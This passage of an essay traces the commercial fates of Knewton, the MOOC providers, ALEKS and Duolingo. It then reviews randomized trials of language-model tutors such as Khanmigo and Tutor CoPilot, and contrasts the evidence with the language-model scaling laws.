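In January 2016 Knewton (2016) announced that it and Pearson had recently renewed their partnership in higher education. That summer Pearson's chief executive, John Fallon, told investors that the next generation of MyLab products would use in-house technology, and a colleague added, "we'll be phasing out Knewton." Ferreira stepped down as Knewton's chief executive in December but kept a seat on the board. Wan (2017) reported the split in May 2017 in *Pearson, an Investor in Knewton, Is ‘Phasing Out’ Partnership on Adaptive Products*.

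Pearson explained that it could now do the work itself and was simplifying its technology. Ferreira thought that some publishers found his product too demanding: "Knewton is a Ferrari, but we're in a Kia market." Knewton's engine needed content that people had tagged and mapped, and Wan notes that not every publisher would commit the time and staff. McGraw-Hill had never signed up with Knewton. It bought two adaptive learning companies, ALEKS and Area9, and by one newspaper's estimate spent more than $700 million on its own system.

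The split is good evidence against Ferreira's forecast that one company would do this for the whole world. If pooling answers from many publishers had produced recommendations that nobody else could match, Pearson would have had a strong reason to stay, but it decided it could manage without them.

Pearson's decision to replace Knewton is weak evidence that the engine was bad. Nobody published a comparison of Knewton's recommendations with those of Pearson's replacement, and Pearson was retreating from several businesses at the time, including American school courseware. Colleges may not have been able to tell the difference. Trace Urdan, an education market analyst, told Wan that publishers routinely used adaptive technology to sell their content over free materials. A publisher that mainly needed a selling point would have had little reason to pay for the best version.

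### Alta and the sale to Wiley

In January 2018 Knewton began selling its own courses. Campus Technology's *Knewton Releases $44 Adaptive Digital Textbooks* (2018) describes the new line, called Alta, as 33 titles in mathematics, statistics, reasoning, economics and chemistry. Students paid $44 for two years of access. Knewton wanted control of "all aspects of the user experience", which it had lacked under licensing.

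Knewton kept the price low by building the courses mostly from openly licensed material that cost it nothing. Such material made up about 90 percent of the content, according to *Knewton Personalizes Learning with the Power of AI*, a student's analysis from Harvard's D3 Institute. But Knewton now had to win over instructors itself, a job the publishers' sales staff had done before. By May 2019 more than 300 colleges used Alta. Knewton had by then raised more than $180 million in venture capital, according to Flashes & Flames' *Wiley buys higher ed tech* (2019). At $44 a course, it would have had to sell about 4 million courses to bring in that much revenue, before costs.

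In a Knewton study of more than 10,000 students, those who completed their Alta assignments to mastery did better in their courses, and the difference was largest among struggling students. The comparison can't isolate the software's effect, because diligent students are more likely both to finish assignments and to pass.

Wiley, a publisher of textbooks and academic journals, announced in May 2019 that it would buy Knewton's assets, but did not disclose the price. According to its *Quarterly Report*, Wiley spent $73.2 million on acquiring businesses in the three months to July 31, 2019. Of that, $55.9 million went to buying zyBooks, which sold interactive textbooks, so Wiley paid an estimated $17.3 million for Knewton. This is slightly more than the price of under $17 million often given in accounts of the sale.

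The subtraction gives only a rough estimate of Knewton's price. The first figure leaves out any cash held by the companies Wiley bought, while the second is the full price of zyBooks. Correcting for this could raise the estimate to $19.6 million at most, because zyBooks had only $2.3 million in total current assets. If Wiley bought anything else that quarter, Knewton's share was smaller, and the estimate excludes any payments due later. The Harvard analysis gives a range of $10 million to $25 million. On any of these figures, Wiley paid a small fraction, probably about a tenth, of what investors had put into Knewton.

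Knewton's low sales explain much of the price Wiley paid for it. STM Publishing News (2019) reported that zyBooks expected revenue of $14 million for the year, so Wiley paid about four times annual sales for that company. Publishers Weekly's *Wiley Posts Q3 Gains in Sales, Earnings* (2020) reports that zyBooks and Knewton together added $6 million to Wiley's revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2020. If a quarter of zyBooks' expected annual sales fell in that period, Knewton brought in about $2.5 million, which suggests revenue of perhaps $10 million a year. This is only a guess, because textbook sales are concentrated at the start of terms.

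Knewton's Alta courseware outlasted the company. Wiley added a calculus course to it in January 2020 (*Wiley Launches Mastery-Based Adaptive Courseware for Calculus*). According to *Wiley Broadens Access to Knewton Alta in Mathematics* (2020), the remedial mathematics course would be free from May 2021 to students at colleges that had adopted Alta for their mathematics sequence.

Texas Adult Education and Literacy's *Approved List of Distance Curriculum* (2024) includes Alta for adults studying basic mathematics. Texas credits those students by the time they spend on activities, not by the engine's estimates of mastery. Alta was still running in February 2026, when Pingoru's *Wiley Knewton Alta Outage History* recorded an interruption of just over an hour. Its survival under an owner with a catalog and a sales force suggests that Knewton's technology was usable but that the company cost too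 much to run for what it sold.

### Udacity and edX

The MOOC providers gradually started charging for the parts of a course that people would pay for. Coursera began requiring payment for graded assignments in some courses in 2016, and edX did the same at the end of 2018. Free users could usually still watch the lectures. Both companies also sold online degrees, but universities set the admission rules and tuition.

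Udacity moved furthest from the free university course. In 2014, a year after Thrun changed direction, it introduced "nanodegrees", short paid programs in job skills, the first of them with the telephone company AT&T. Investors valued Udacity at $1 billion in 2015, but in 2019 it laid off about a fifth of its staff. The consulting firm Accenture announced in March 2024 that it would buy Udacity for an undisclosed sum, as part of a $1 billion plan to build a training business called LearnVantage.

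Udacity's sale shows that its employer-training business had some value to a firm that already advised employers. It provides almost no evidence about whether free courses could replace universities, because Udacity had stopped trying to replace them more than ten years earlier.

Harvard and MIT had set up edX as a nonprofit, with a combined commitment of $60 million. In June 2021 they agreed to sell it for $800 million to 2U, a company that builds and markets online degrees for universities for a share of the tuition. The money went to a nonprofit that the two universities continued to lead. 2U wanted edX's millions of registered users because some might enroll in its degree programs, and finding students through advertising was expensive.

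2U borrowed $475 million to help pay for edX. In July 2024 it filed for bankruptcy protection, with its lenders agreeing to cut its debt by more than half, and in September it emerged as a private company that still owned edX. The bankruptcy is evidence that 2U had taken on more debt than its income could support. It didn't result from any finding that edX's courses taught badly, and the courses stayed online throughout. The sale price isn't evidence that they taught well either, because it reflected what 2U expected to earn from edX's audience.

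### Coursera

Coursera became the largest of the three. It went public in March 2021 at a valuation of about $4.3 billion. Coursera (2026) reported 197 million registered learners at the end of 2025, and Savla (2026) reported revenue of $758 million for that year in *Coursera’s Udemy deal accelerates shift towards enterprise learning*. That is less than $4 per registered learner, because most people who register pay nothing.

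Coursera's number of registered learners has grown faster than its revenue. In the first quarter of 2026, the company reported 17 percent more registered learners than a year earlier and 9 percent more revenue (Coursera, 2026).

On May 11, 2026, Coursera completed its merger with Udemy, a marketplace where instructors sell their own video courses. Coursera said the combined company had more than 290 million learners and 18,000 business customers. The learner total probably counts people registered with both companies twice. Coursera alone had only 1,729 paying business customers in March, so if the two companies count them in the same way, about nine in ten came from Udemy. Analysts surveyed for Savla's article expected business customers to provide about half of 2026 revenue, $596 million of about $1.2 billion. In 2025, Coursera earned about a third of its revenue from business customers.

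Most of the growth in Coursera's 2026 results came from its merger with Udemy. *Coursera Q2 Earnings Call Highlights* (Walen, 2026) reported second-quarter revenue of $299 million, up 60 percent, but revenue fell 1 percent when Udemy's earlier sales were included in both years. In the third quarter, the first full quarter after the merger, revenue was $377 million, but executives said consumer demand was below their growth ambitions (Edgeman, 2026, *Coursera Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*).

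Whether Coursera is profitable depends on the measure. In the second quarter of 2026 it reported $42.7 million of adjusted EBITDA, which leaves out interest, taxes, the falling value of assets and some other costs. When the operating costs among these are included, it lost about 28 cents per dollar of revenue, up from 8 cents a year earlier. The merger probably accounts for much of the increase. StockStory's *Coursera’s (NYSE:COUR) Q2 CY2026* (2026), which gives these figures, put the enlarged company's market value at $1.68 billion in July, well under half of what investors had valued Coursera alone at in 2021.

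Coursera announced job cuts that month, according to Reuters' *Coursera va supprimer des emplois dans le cadre de la restructuration* (2026). In November it said it would cut about 10 percent of its staff worldwide and pay $14 million to $17 million in severance, according to Eastmoney's *Coursera将裁减约10%的全球员工* (2026).

Workers and employers evidently want short courses in job skills. Axios' *Coursera, Udemy complete merger to build AI-era skills giant* (2026) reports Coursera's own count of one enrollment in a generative AI course every three seconds, a rate of more than 10 million a year. But enrollment counts misled people in 2012, and neither enrollment nor revenue measures how many people finished a course or could do the work afterward. Despite many predictions of the end of MOOCs, Coursera has survived by selling to a narrower group than its founders had hoped to reach.

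### AltSchool, ALEKS and Duolingo

AltSchool ran its own schools to try to avoid slow buyers. Max Ventilla, a former Google executive, founded it in 2013 and opened small private schools in California and New York, where engineers worked beside teachers on software that gave each child a personal list of work. Investors, including Founders Fund and Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg, put in more than $170 million. EdWeek Market Brief reported a $40 million round in the same week of 2017 as Pearson's departure from Knewton.

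Later that year AltSchool announced that it would close some of its schools and focus on selling its software to others. In 2019 it handed the remaining schools to another operator and renamed itself Altitude Learning. AltSchool had run expensive private schools while selling software to public ones, and its failure mainly shows how hard it was to pay for both. Its schools had small classes and teachers in every room, so they did not test software on its own. There is no published comparison with similar children elsewhere, so nobody can say whether its pupils learned more.

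ALEKS, the adaptive mathematics tutor used in several of the college trials, grew out of research at the University of California, Irvine, in the 1990s. McGraw-Hill bought it in 2013. Like Knewton's engine, it relies on a map of prerequisites. McGraw Hill says that more than 65 million students have used it in over 25 years. In 2026 the company added courses for fourth and fifth grade and for second-semester calculus.

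ALEKS survived without becoming the world's only adaptive learning system because its owner sells textbooks, software and support together, and colleges regularly need to place and teach students in remedial mathematics. Adaptive software can therefore be a lasting business, even though courses built around it had mixed results in the trials.

Duolingo, a language app that opened to the public in 2012, has done better commercially than any company that made the predictions. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Duolingo Q3 2026* (2026) reports 64.9 million daily users in the third quarter, 29 percent more than a year earlier, and revenue of $309 million. That quarter's revenue was more than Knewton ever raised from investors.

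The difference between the two probably has little to do with their models of students. Duolingo estimates each learner's ability and each exercise's difficulty, much as Knewton did, as its researchers explained in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2023. But Duolingo makes its own lessons and deals directly with learners, most of whom use the app for free while a minority subscribe. It didn't depend on a partner such as Pearson that could remove it from a product, or on approval from college committees.

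Luis von Ahn, Duolingo's chief executive, sees the growth in daily users as evidence that putting teaching quality and user growth first is working. Revenue grew by about 14 percent, half as fast as daily use, so the company has been earning less from each user. The growth in daily users is clear evidence that the focus on user growth is working, but it is weaker evidence of good teaching, because people also return to an app for its games, reminders and streaks, which record how many days in a row they have practiced. Koedinger's warning about optimizing for the wrong thing therefore applies to any company that judges its lessons by whether people come back the next day.

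## 2023 to 2026: language-model tutors and the evidence on them

In 2023 the forecast of a tutor for every student returned, based on the same evidence. Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, said in a TED talk that AI could bring "probably the biggest positive transformation that education has ever seen". According to Khan Academy's *Sal Khan’s 2023 TED Talk*, every student would have a personal AI tutor and every teacher an AI assistant, and Khan started his argument from Bloom's two-sigma result. Koller had used Bloom's figure the same way in her 2012 TED talk. Reviews had since found much smaller effects from human tutoring. Khan's quoted prediction includes no date or measure.

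Khan Academy used its early access to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to build Khanmigo, a chatbot that coaches students through the site's exercises without giving them the answers. Khanmigo launched in 2023 and was one of the first such tutors in American schools. In 2025 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave their general chatbots learning modes that also lead students through a problem with questions and hints.

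### What the models could do that older software could not

Knewton's engine chose among exercises that publishers had written, and Cognitive Tutor recognized only the steps and errors that its developers had programmed. A language model can solve most school problems, accept an answer in the student's own words, and write an explanation that fits it.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) paraphrases an exchange between a student and Khanmigo. The student asked whether the answer was 60 degrees. Khanmigo confirmed it and asked how the student had worked it out. The student explained that the angle was less than 90 degrees and all the other choices were bigger, so it had to be 60. No author had to foresee this reasoning by elimination or write a reply to it.

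The program that Oreopoulos and Low studied cost about $15 per student per year, while intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars.

People still had to write much of the teaching material. Khan reports in *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI* that the models have become far better at math since 2022 but still struggle to produce content that matches school standards on the spot. They work better alongside exercises that people have written. Language models have also done worse than small specialized networks at predicting which questions a student will get wrong. Language models removed most of the work of writing hints and replies, but people still had to decide what to teach and in what order.

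### Better practice, worse exams

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial that critics of AI tutors cite most. Nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practiced math over four sessions during lessons with their teachers. Some used a chatbot much like ChatGPT. Others used a version called GPT Tutor, which drew on their teachers' guidance to give hints and withheld the answers. A control group had only textbooks and notes. All the students then took an exam without AI.

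During practice, students with the plain chatbot scored 48 percent higher than the control group, and those with GPT Tutor scored 127 percent higher. On the exam, the plain chatbot group scored 17 percent lower than the control group. These are relative figures, so if the control group had averaged 60 points on the exam, the chatbot group would have averaged about 50. The GPT Tutor group did about as well as the control group, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine.

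Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used the plain chatbot as a crutch. GPT Tutor's result is harder to explain, because students more than doubled their practice scores but learned no more than students with a textbook. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, suggest that some students may have lost interest once they saw that the tutor would not give them the answers. The trial also creates a problem for adaptive software, because Bayesian knowledge tracing would have counted these students' right answers as signs of knowledge and moved them on to material they weren't ready for.

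Later experiments have had mixed results on whether a tutor should hold back answers. A November 2026 evidence review for Stanford University by Walker, Fesler and colleagues describes an experiment with 199 American college students. Those who got the correct answer and an explanation at once scored higher afterward than those who first got encouragement and hints. In another experiment, 211 undergraduates studied an unfamiliar technical topic with either AI or traditional resources, and the AI group knew more immediately afterward and a week later. The gains lasted better among students who had mainly asked for explanations than among those who had the AI draft their essays. But the students chose how to use the AI, and the more serious ones may have asked for more explanations.

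### Lessons with the dialogue built in

In some trials, a teacher or a course made talking with the AI part of the lesson. The most favorable result from these trials came from Harvard, where the physics lecturers Gregory Kestin and Kelly Miller tested an AI tutor on 194 students in fall 2023. Each student took one lesson in class and another at home with the tutor in consecutive weeks, with half starting in class and half starting with the tutor. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024), the average score was 4.4 after the AI lesson and 3.6 after the class, and the gains were about twice as large with the AI. Those figures imply a starting average of about 2.8 and gains of roughly 1.6 points with the AI and 0.8 in class.

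The class was a demanding comparison because it used an active-learning method that the department had refined for years. No teacher was present during the AI lesson, but Kestin and Miller's team had written the tutor's instructions for each lesson. The students were at Harvard, had agreed to take part, and took the test right after the lesson. The trial shows that an AI tutor can introduce a topic very well to students who work through it. Kestin thinks such tutors should prepare students for class rather than replace it.

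In June and July 2024, the World Bank ran an after-school English program in nine public schools in Benin City, Nigeria. Students could attend twelve 90-minute sessions in a computer lab, where they worked in pairs with Microsoft's free chatbot, Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4. A teacher supplied the opening prompt, walked around and kept the pairs on task, but did not teach the material. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports that 52 percent of eligible students signed up. The researchers chose participants from these volunteers by lottery, and those chosen attended 72 percent of the sessions on average.

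The chosen students scored 0.31 SD higher than the other volunteers on a final test that included questions about AI and digital skills, which the program had taught. The effect on English alone was 0.23 SD. On the school's ordinary end-of-year English exam, which covered much more than the program had, it was 0.21 SD. The exam result is more convincing because the researchers didn't write the exam.

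The trial doesn't show how much of this came from the chatbot, because the program offered 18 hours of supervised English practice after school and no group had those hours without AI. De Simone and colleagues cite an after-school program in India that used older adaptive software and raised scores by 0.37 SD in math and 0.23 SD in Hindi over four and a half months. The Nigerian program took only six weeks, which counts in its favor.

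De Simone and colleagues found that each extra day of attendance was associated with a gain of about 0.031 SD, and they predicted 1.2 to 2.2 SD from a full school year, a range that includes Bloom's 2 SD. The prediction assumes that the hundredth session would teach as much as the fifth. It also assumes that attendance caused the gains, although students who came more often were probably keener to begin with.

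A trial in Ghana had a similar effect size. Students in eleven schools used a math tutor called Rori through a messaging app for about an hour a week, and their scores grew by 0.36 SD more than those of students without it. Google tested the Guided Learning mode of its Gemini chatbot for eight weeks. Teachers used it in half their math lessons, set the objectives, and had students work in pairs. Walker and colleagues list this trial among those with immediate learning gains.

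One trial tested Knewton's idea that software should choose the order of exercises. In Taiwan, 770 high-school students took a five-month programming course with the same GPT-4o tutor. For some, the software chose the next problem based on how the student had worked and talked with the tutor, while the rest went from easy to hard in a fixed order. The adaptive group scored 0.15 SD higher on a certification exam taken without AI, almost the same as the 0.16 SD from the adaptive feature in the 2018 American economics course. The Taiwanese course's adaptive ordering especially helped beginners, whom the economics software had not helped much.

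### AI that helps the tutor

Tutor CoPilot, a tool from Stanford, helps human tutors who chat with students online. When a tutor presses a button, a language model suggests three possible replies, such as a question that gets the student to look at a mistake again. The tool never messages students directly, and the tutor can edit a suggestion or ignore it.

Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) gave *Tutor CoPilot*, a language-model assistant for human tutors, to a randomly chosen half of the tutors in a math program for a southern US school district. The trial lasted about seven weeks and covered 783 tutors and 1,013 students in grades three to six, nearly all of whom had scored below grade level. Students whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to pass the short quiz at the end of a lesson. The gain was 9 points for students of the lowest-rated tutors. Tutors with the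 tool asked more probing questions and gave less empty praise. They clicked on it about once per session on average, and it cost about $20 per tutor per year.

The researchers had planned to judge the tool mainly by a standardized year-end test, but dropped that plan because students moved between tutors with and without the tool. They roughly estimate that a full year with the tool would add 0.024 SD on that test, about a seventh of what large human tutoring programs achieve. The 4-point gain is probably smaller than it sounds, though a cheap improvement to weak tutors is still worth having.

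In another Turkish experiment, secondary teachers received a general AI tool and mostly used it to produce classroom materials that they hardly revised. Walker and colleagues found that average test scores did not change significantly, but that scores fell among students of the weaker teachers.

### Two years with Khanmigo

Most of these trials were short and had someone start the conversation for the student. Oreopoulos and Low tested the effect of simply making an AI tutor available in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, during the 2024–25 and 2025–26 school years.

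The students were behind in math and attended daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight with a teacher or specialist. In each school the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The other grades kept their usual teacher-led practice, combined with other math software in 14 of the 18 schools.

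Assignment to the program raised scores on the district's standardized math test by about 0.06 SD per school year, an effect just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The gain was 0.02 SD in the first year and 0.08 in the second, when students practiced more. The researchers estimate that each hour of practice raised scores by 0.0072 SD. A separate study of Khan Academy without the AI tutor found an average gain of 0.0047 SD per hour, and 0.0086 in the classrooms that used it best. Practice on Khan Academy alone could therefore explain the whole gain.

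The message records explain why the tutor may have added so little. They cover 563 students in the second year. Almost all of them, 96 percent, messaged Khanmigo at least once. But the median student sent it a message on only a third of the days spent practicing, and in only 17 percent of the exercise sessions that included a mistake. Oreopoulos and Low sorted the messages by type:

| Kind of message | Share of messages |
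|---|---|
| Bare answers to Khanmigo's own questions | 39.4% |
| Clicks on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| "idk", demands for the answer and similar | 12.6% |
| Off-task, such as requests for jokes | 9.3% |

One student asked for an essay on the history of pizza. Another asked for the answer, saying there was no point in trying again after getting the question wrong. The largest category is hard to interpret because a tutor that keeps asking questions will get many short answers.

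On January 29, 2026, Khan Academy made Khanmigo's chat window open automatically. Researchers found no detectable change in how often students wrote to it.

### Students who could leave the tutor alone

Younger children used an AI reading tutor even less. A Stanford team led by Carly Robinson studied the tutor in two high-poverty school districts, where children were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions a week. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) reports that children in an after-school program averaged about two minutes a week on their own and three with a human helper to encourage them. Children using it in class averaged a little over five minutes alone and almost ten with a helper. Many didn't log on at all in a typical week, and those who did tended to be stronger readers already.

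Reading scores did not differ meaningfully between children with and without a helper. The researchers had no group without the AI tutor, and Robinson said of how much children used it that the team "never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out" whether it could teach reading.

Utah's usage figures for Amira, an AI program that listens to children read aloud, are just as low. An outside evaluation found that at-risk readers who used it did better than similar children who didn't. But *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* (Jacobson, 2026) reports that only 249 of 8,036 such children in grades one to three, or 3 percent, reached the recommended usage. Researchers had already seen this with older software, whose best results often came from a small minority of heavy users, and one of them named it the "5 percent problem". Amira's chief executive, Mark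 Angel, replied that many independent teams had found the program effective, and the company stresses that schools must implement it well.

Students who make little use of AI tutors may still use general chatbots. Walker and colleagues describe an analysis of an adaptive math platform after ChatGPT came out. Students began to spend less time on text-only practice problems, which they could easily paste into a chatbot, than on problems with graphs. They then did worse on the text problems, relative to the graph problems, on supervised tests. The most likely explanation is that they had let the chatbot do some of the practice. If so, general chatbots may have made the older adaptive software less effective, since it relies on students answering the problems themselves.

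Oreopoulos and colleagues tried to make the tutor hard to ignore. In March 2026 they gave more than 6,000 middle-school students in Hamilton County a one-period review lesson on a platform they had built. A randomly chosen half had an AI tutor that appeared without being asked, and the other half used the same platform without it. Some students in each half, also chosen at random, had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. This gave them a reason to understand the help, because copying one answer wouldn't get them through the next question.

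Students with the AI tutor worked more slowly but were more likely to get the next attempt right after a mistake. On a quiz without AI a week later, students with both the tutor and the three-in-a-row rule scored about three percentage points higher on the first topic they had practiced than students with the rule alone. That gain is only marginally significant, but about as large as the benefit of having practiced the topic at all. The rule alone made students practice much more but did not clearly improve their later scores.

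This study best isolates what a language model adds, because the comparison group had the same videos, exercises and worked solutions. It found a small gain after a single lesson.

### The trials side by side

Students took the tests below without AI, though in the Tutor CoPilot trial the quiz came at the end of the tutoring session.

| Trial | Students and length | Teacher's role | How much they used it | Result |
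|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, Turkey | Nearly 1,000 in high school; four sessions | Ran the lessons; guided the hints in GPT Tutor | Practice took place in class | Plain chatbot: exam 17% worse. GPT Tutor: no difference |
| Kestin and Miller, Harvard | 194 undergraduates; two lessons | Wrote the AI's instructions; absent during the AI lesson | One assigned lesson at home | About twice the gain of a class |
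| De Simone and colleagues, Nigeria | Volunteers in nine high schools; six weeks | Present, guiding but not teaching | 52% signed up; 72% attendance | 0.23 SD in English |
| Wang and colleagues, Tutor CoPilot | 1,013 in grades 3–6; seven weeks | Human tutor did all the talking | About one click per session, by tutors | 4 points more likely to pass a quiz |
| Oreopoulos and Low, Khanmigo | Remedial students in 18 middle schools; two years | Led small groups | Median student wrote to it in 17% of sessions with a mistake | About 0.06 SD per year |
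| Oreopoulos and colleagues, built-in tutor | Over 6,000 in middle school; one lesson | Ordinary class | Tutor appeared unasked | About 3 points on one topic, with a mastery rule |
| Robinson's team, reading tutor | Elementary pupils in two districts; one school year | Helper for some children | 2 to 10 minutes a week, of 60 planned | No difference with or without a helper; no group without AI |

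### What Khan Academy says now

Khan told Chalkbeat that the first Khanmigo had been a "non-event" for most students. Some readers took this to mean that AI tutoring had failed, and Khan wrote his article about Khanmigo's first chapter partly to correct them. In it he concedes that the first version did not change learning as much as many people had hoped, but maintains that it worked as intended for the students who engaged with it.

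Khan's reply to the Tennessee trial, *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, accepts that students rarely used Khanmigo and asks readers to focus on a higher figure, 0.14 SD for a full year of participation. Khan writes that the researchers got it by isolating the students who stayed in the remedial program all year. In fact, they divided the second-year effect on everyone assigned, 0.084 SD, by the share still taking part, 61 percent. They deliberately avoided isolating the students who stayed, because students leave the program when their scores improve. Dividing this way assumes that students who left kept no benefit from their earlier practice. If they kept some, the true figure is lower than 0.14.

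Khan Academy's staff and its critics disagree about why students didn't use the tutor. In an article carried by the Fort Worth Star-Telegram, Kristen DiCerbo, the organization's chief learning officer, said the AI can only respond to what students ask. Khan Academy had found that many students don't know how to ask. A school superintendent in the same article said her students had improved with practice. The math educator Dan Meyer, in *RIP Khanmigo & Edtech Industry Dreams of AI Tutors*, replied that children are famous for asking questions. He thinks the more likely explanation is that chatbots are bad at inviting and answering them. Meyer also quotes Khan's newer view that "our biggest lever is really investing in the human systems."

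Khan Academy has since rebuilt Khanmigo to ask students to explain their answers during practice. According to the organization's *Learning in the Open*, the new version can also suggest a review of earlier skills, and Khan Academy planned to bring it to all partner districts in summer 2026.

### Is the remaining problem technical?

There is good evidence that capable models removed a real obstacle. In 2012 nobody could have set up the Nigerian program with a free chatbot and lesson prompts, or built software to teach a Harvard physics lesson through open conversation without years of programming. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is already good enough to tutor a keen student who wants to use it that way. Most of the models in these trials were GPT-4 or others of its generation, usually limited to typed text, and the models available in late 2026 are much stronger. Oreopoulos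 and Low can't rule out that a tutor with a voice, a view of the student's work and a memory of past lessons would draw more students in.

The evidence that the old limits persist comes from the longest trial and the trials closest to ordinary use. The gains in Tennessee fall within the 0.05 to 0.20 SD that math practice software had produced for two decades. The keen student in Oreopoulos's remark is the same kind of student who finished MOOCs. Most students ignored Khanmigo when they made a mistake, even though it was free to them and one click away in a compulsory lesson, so cost, access and lack of time don't explain why they didn't use it.

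The disagreement is therefore about whether a better tutor can itself motivate students. So far, the students who used AI tutors a lot had volunteered, were taking a demanding college course, or had a teacher or a rule keeping them at it. Better design may help, as the three-in-a-row rule did, but opening the chat window automatically changed nothing, and even a human helper added only a few minutes a week to students' time on the reading tutor. Susanna Loeb, who directs Stanford's research center on tutoring, told Jacobson that a teacher, a parent or someone else at school will have to create the conditions in which students want to use an AI tutor. Walker and colleagues found no evidence yet on whether any of these tools produces lasting learning gains.

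The redesigned Khanmigo is a fairer test of the optimistic view because it starts the conversation. The useful measures would be whether students respond after more than 17 percent of their mistakes and whether they then learn more per hour than students using Khan Academy without it.

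## Why data and scale succeeded elsewhere

Khanmigo runs on a language model, and language models were developed on the bet that data and scale would be enough. The bet succeeded, and the models improved after researchers had published measurable forecasts of that improvement.

### What the scaling laws forecast

A language model learns by guessing the next token, a word or piece of a word, in ordinary text. Researchers score it by its loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 3.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5 percent for the right token, and a loss of 2.3 to about 10 percent.

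Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how the loss falls as everything grows. Their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and trained on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The loss followed a simple formula for each quantity. For a model of the best size for its computing budget C, it was

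L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where C₀ is a constant fitted to the results. Ten times the computing multiplies the loss by 0.89, so a loss of 3.0 becomes 2.67, and the typical probability of the right token rises from 5 to 7 percent. Halving the loss takes about a million times the computing. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 book on the theory of deep learning, treats such laws as local descriptions, because the slope can differ from one range to another. Their value was regularity. The trend in computing held over eight orders of magnitude, so a developer could estimate the loss of a large model before paying to train it.

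Kaplan and colleagues gave poor advice about how to spend the money, though. With ten times the computing, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger but only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They traced part of the error to the earlier experiments' fixed training schedule, which made short training runs look worse than they needed to be. They also fitted a fuller formula:

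L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. E is the loss even a perfect model would have, since nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the model trains on more text.

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their analysis against Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters that had trained on 300 billion tokens. They predicted that the same amount of computing would produce a better model if it were a quarter of the size and trained on four times as much text. The resulting model, Chinchilla, beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. It scored 67.5 percent on a benchmark of exam questions in dozens of subjects, more than 7 points higher than Gopher. Developers now often go well past Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter,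 according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), because a small model with extra training costs little to run.

The formulas forecast only the loss. People separately expected a lower loss to bring useful skills, and it largely has. In May 2026 Google reported that a few dozen AI agents working together had built an operating system for $916.92, with no human corrections in the final run. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, writing with three colleagues in their newsletter, pointed out that the "single prompt" behind it ran to many thousands of lines. Someone had therefore already done much of the work. The group still counted the project among the mounting evidence that agents can work for very long periods on certain tasks. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) described rapid progress on tasks whose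 success is easy to verify and "a growing chasm" between those and open-ended ones. Expert reviewers had rejected the research papers that leading agents produced in the authors' first test.

### Five differences between the two cases

| Question | Adaptive software | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Is the training signal the wanted outcome? | No: the models predict answers, and the aim is learning | Nearly: writing the next word well is much of the job of writing |
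| Do the data contain the skill? | Mostly students' answers and clicks, with little good teaching | Explanations, proofs and programs by skilled people |
| How quickly can a developer score a try? | After weeks or months, with a test | At once for a token, within seconds for much code |
| How large did the models get? | Under a million parameters; up to 6 million answers | 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens by 2022 |
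| Must other people act for the result to count? | Yes: the student has to do the work | Sometimes: a program can run without anyone's effort, but advice needs a taker |

The first row matters most. A network that predicts what a good programmer would write next can write the program, but predicting every answer a student was going to give wouldn't teach her anything. Ordinary text also contains bad writing and false statements, so developers train the models further on people's ratings and on tasks that a computer can mark. The equivalent for a tutor would be training on what students still know months later.

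Kaplan and colleagues explained the second difference by arguing that most reasoning tasks can be expressed and judged in language, and that the world's text supplies the examples. Knewton recorded what students did after its engine chose an exercise, but almost nothing about how a good teacher notices that a student has drifted off or gets her to try again. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan distinguishes what a model can learn from the internet from what it must learn by doing. Explaining fractions belongs largely to the first kind, which may be why chatbots became good at it, while keeping a bored twelve-year-old at work probably belongs to the second.

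Education is at its greatest disadvantage in scoring. A training set of 23 billion tokens gives a developer 23 billion scored predictions almost for free. RAND's two-year algebra trial produced four average effects, too few to tune a large network. The exception within education is vocabulary review, where quick quizzes helped review schedules learned from data do well.

The largest student dataset on which Gervet and colleagues compared models held 6 million answers, fewer than the 22 million tokens in the smallest dataset that Kaplan and colleagues used. Chinchilla trained on over 200,000 times as many tokens as the student dataset had answers. Answers and tokens aren't equivalent, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but nobody published a test of student models at anything like Chinchilla's scale. Greater scale might not have helped much, given how little deep knowledge tracing gained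 over simple models. In Hoffmann's formula, the floor E may be high because the records leave out so much about the student.

Anyone who already knows how both cases ended can find five differences that fit, so the table is a weak explanation until it predicts something new. Language-model tutors are a partial check. They have the advantage on only the second and fourth questions, so one would expect good explanations but small gains in ordinary classrooms, which is roughly what the trials found.

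### Should the 2012 case lower trust in forecasts about AI?

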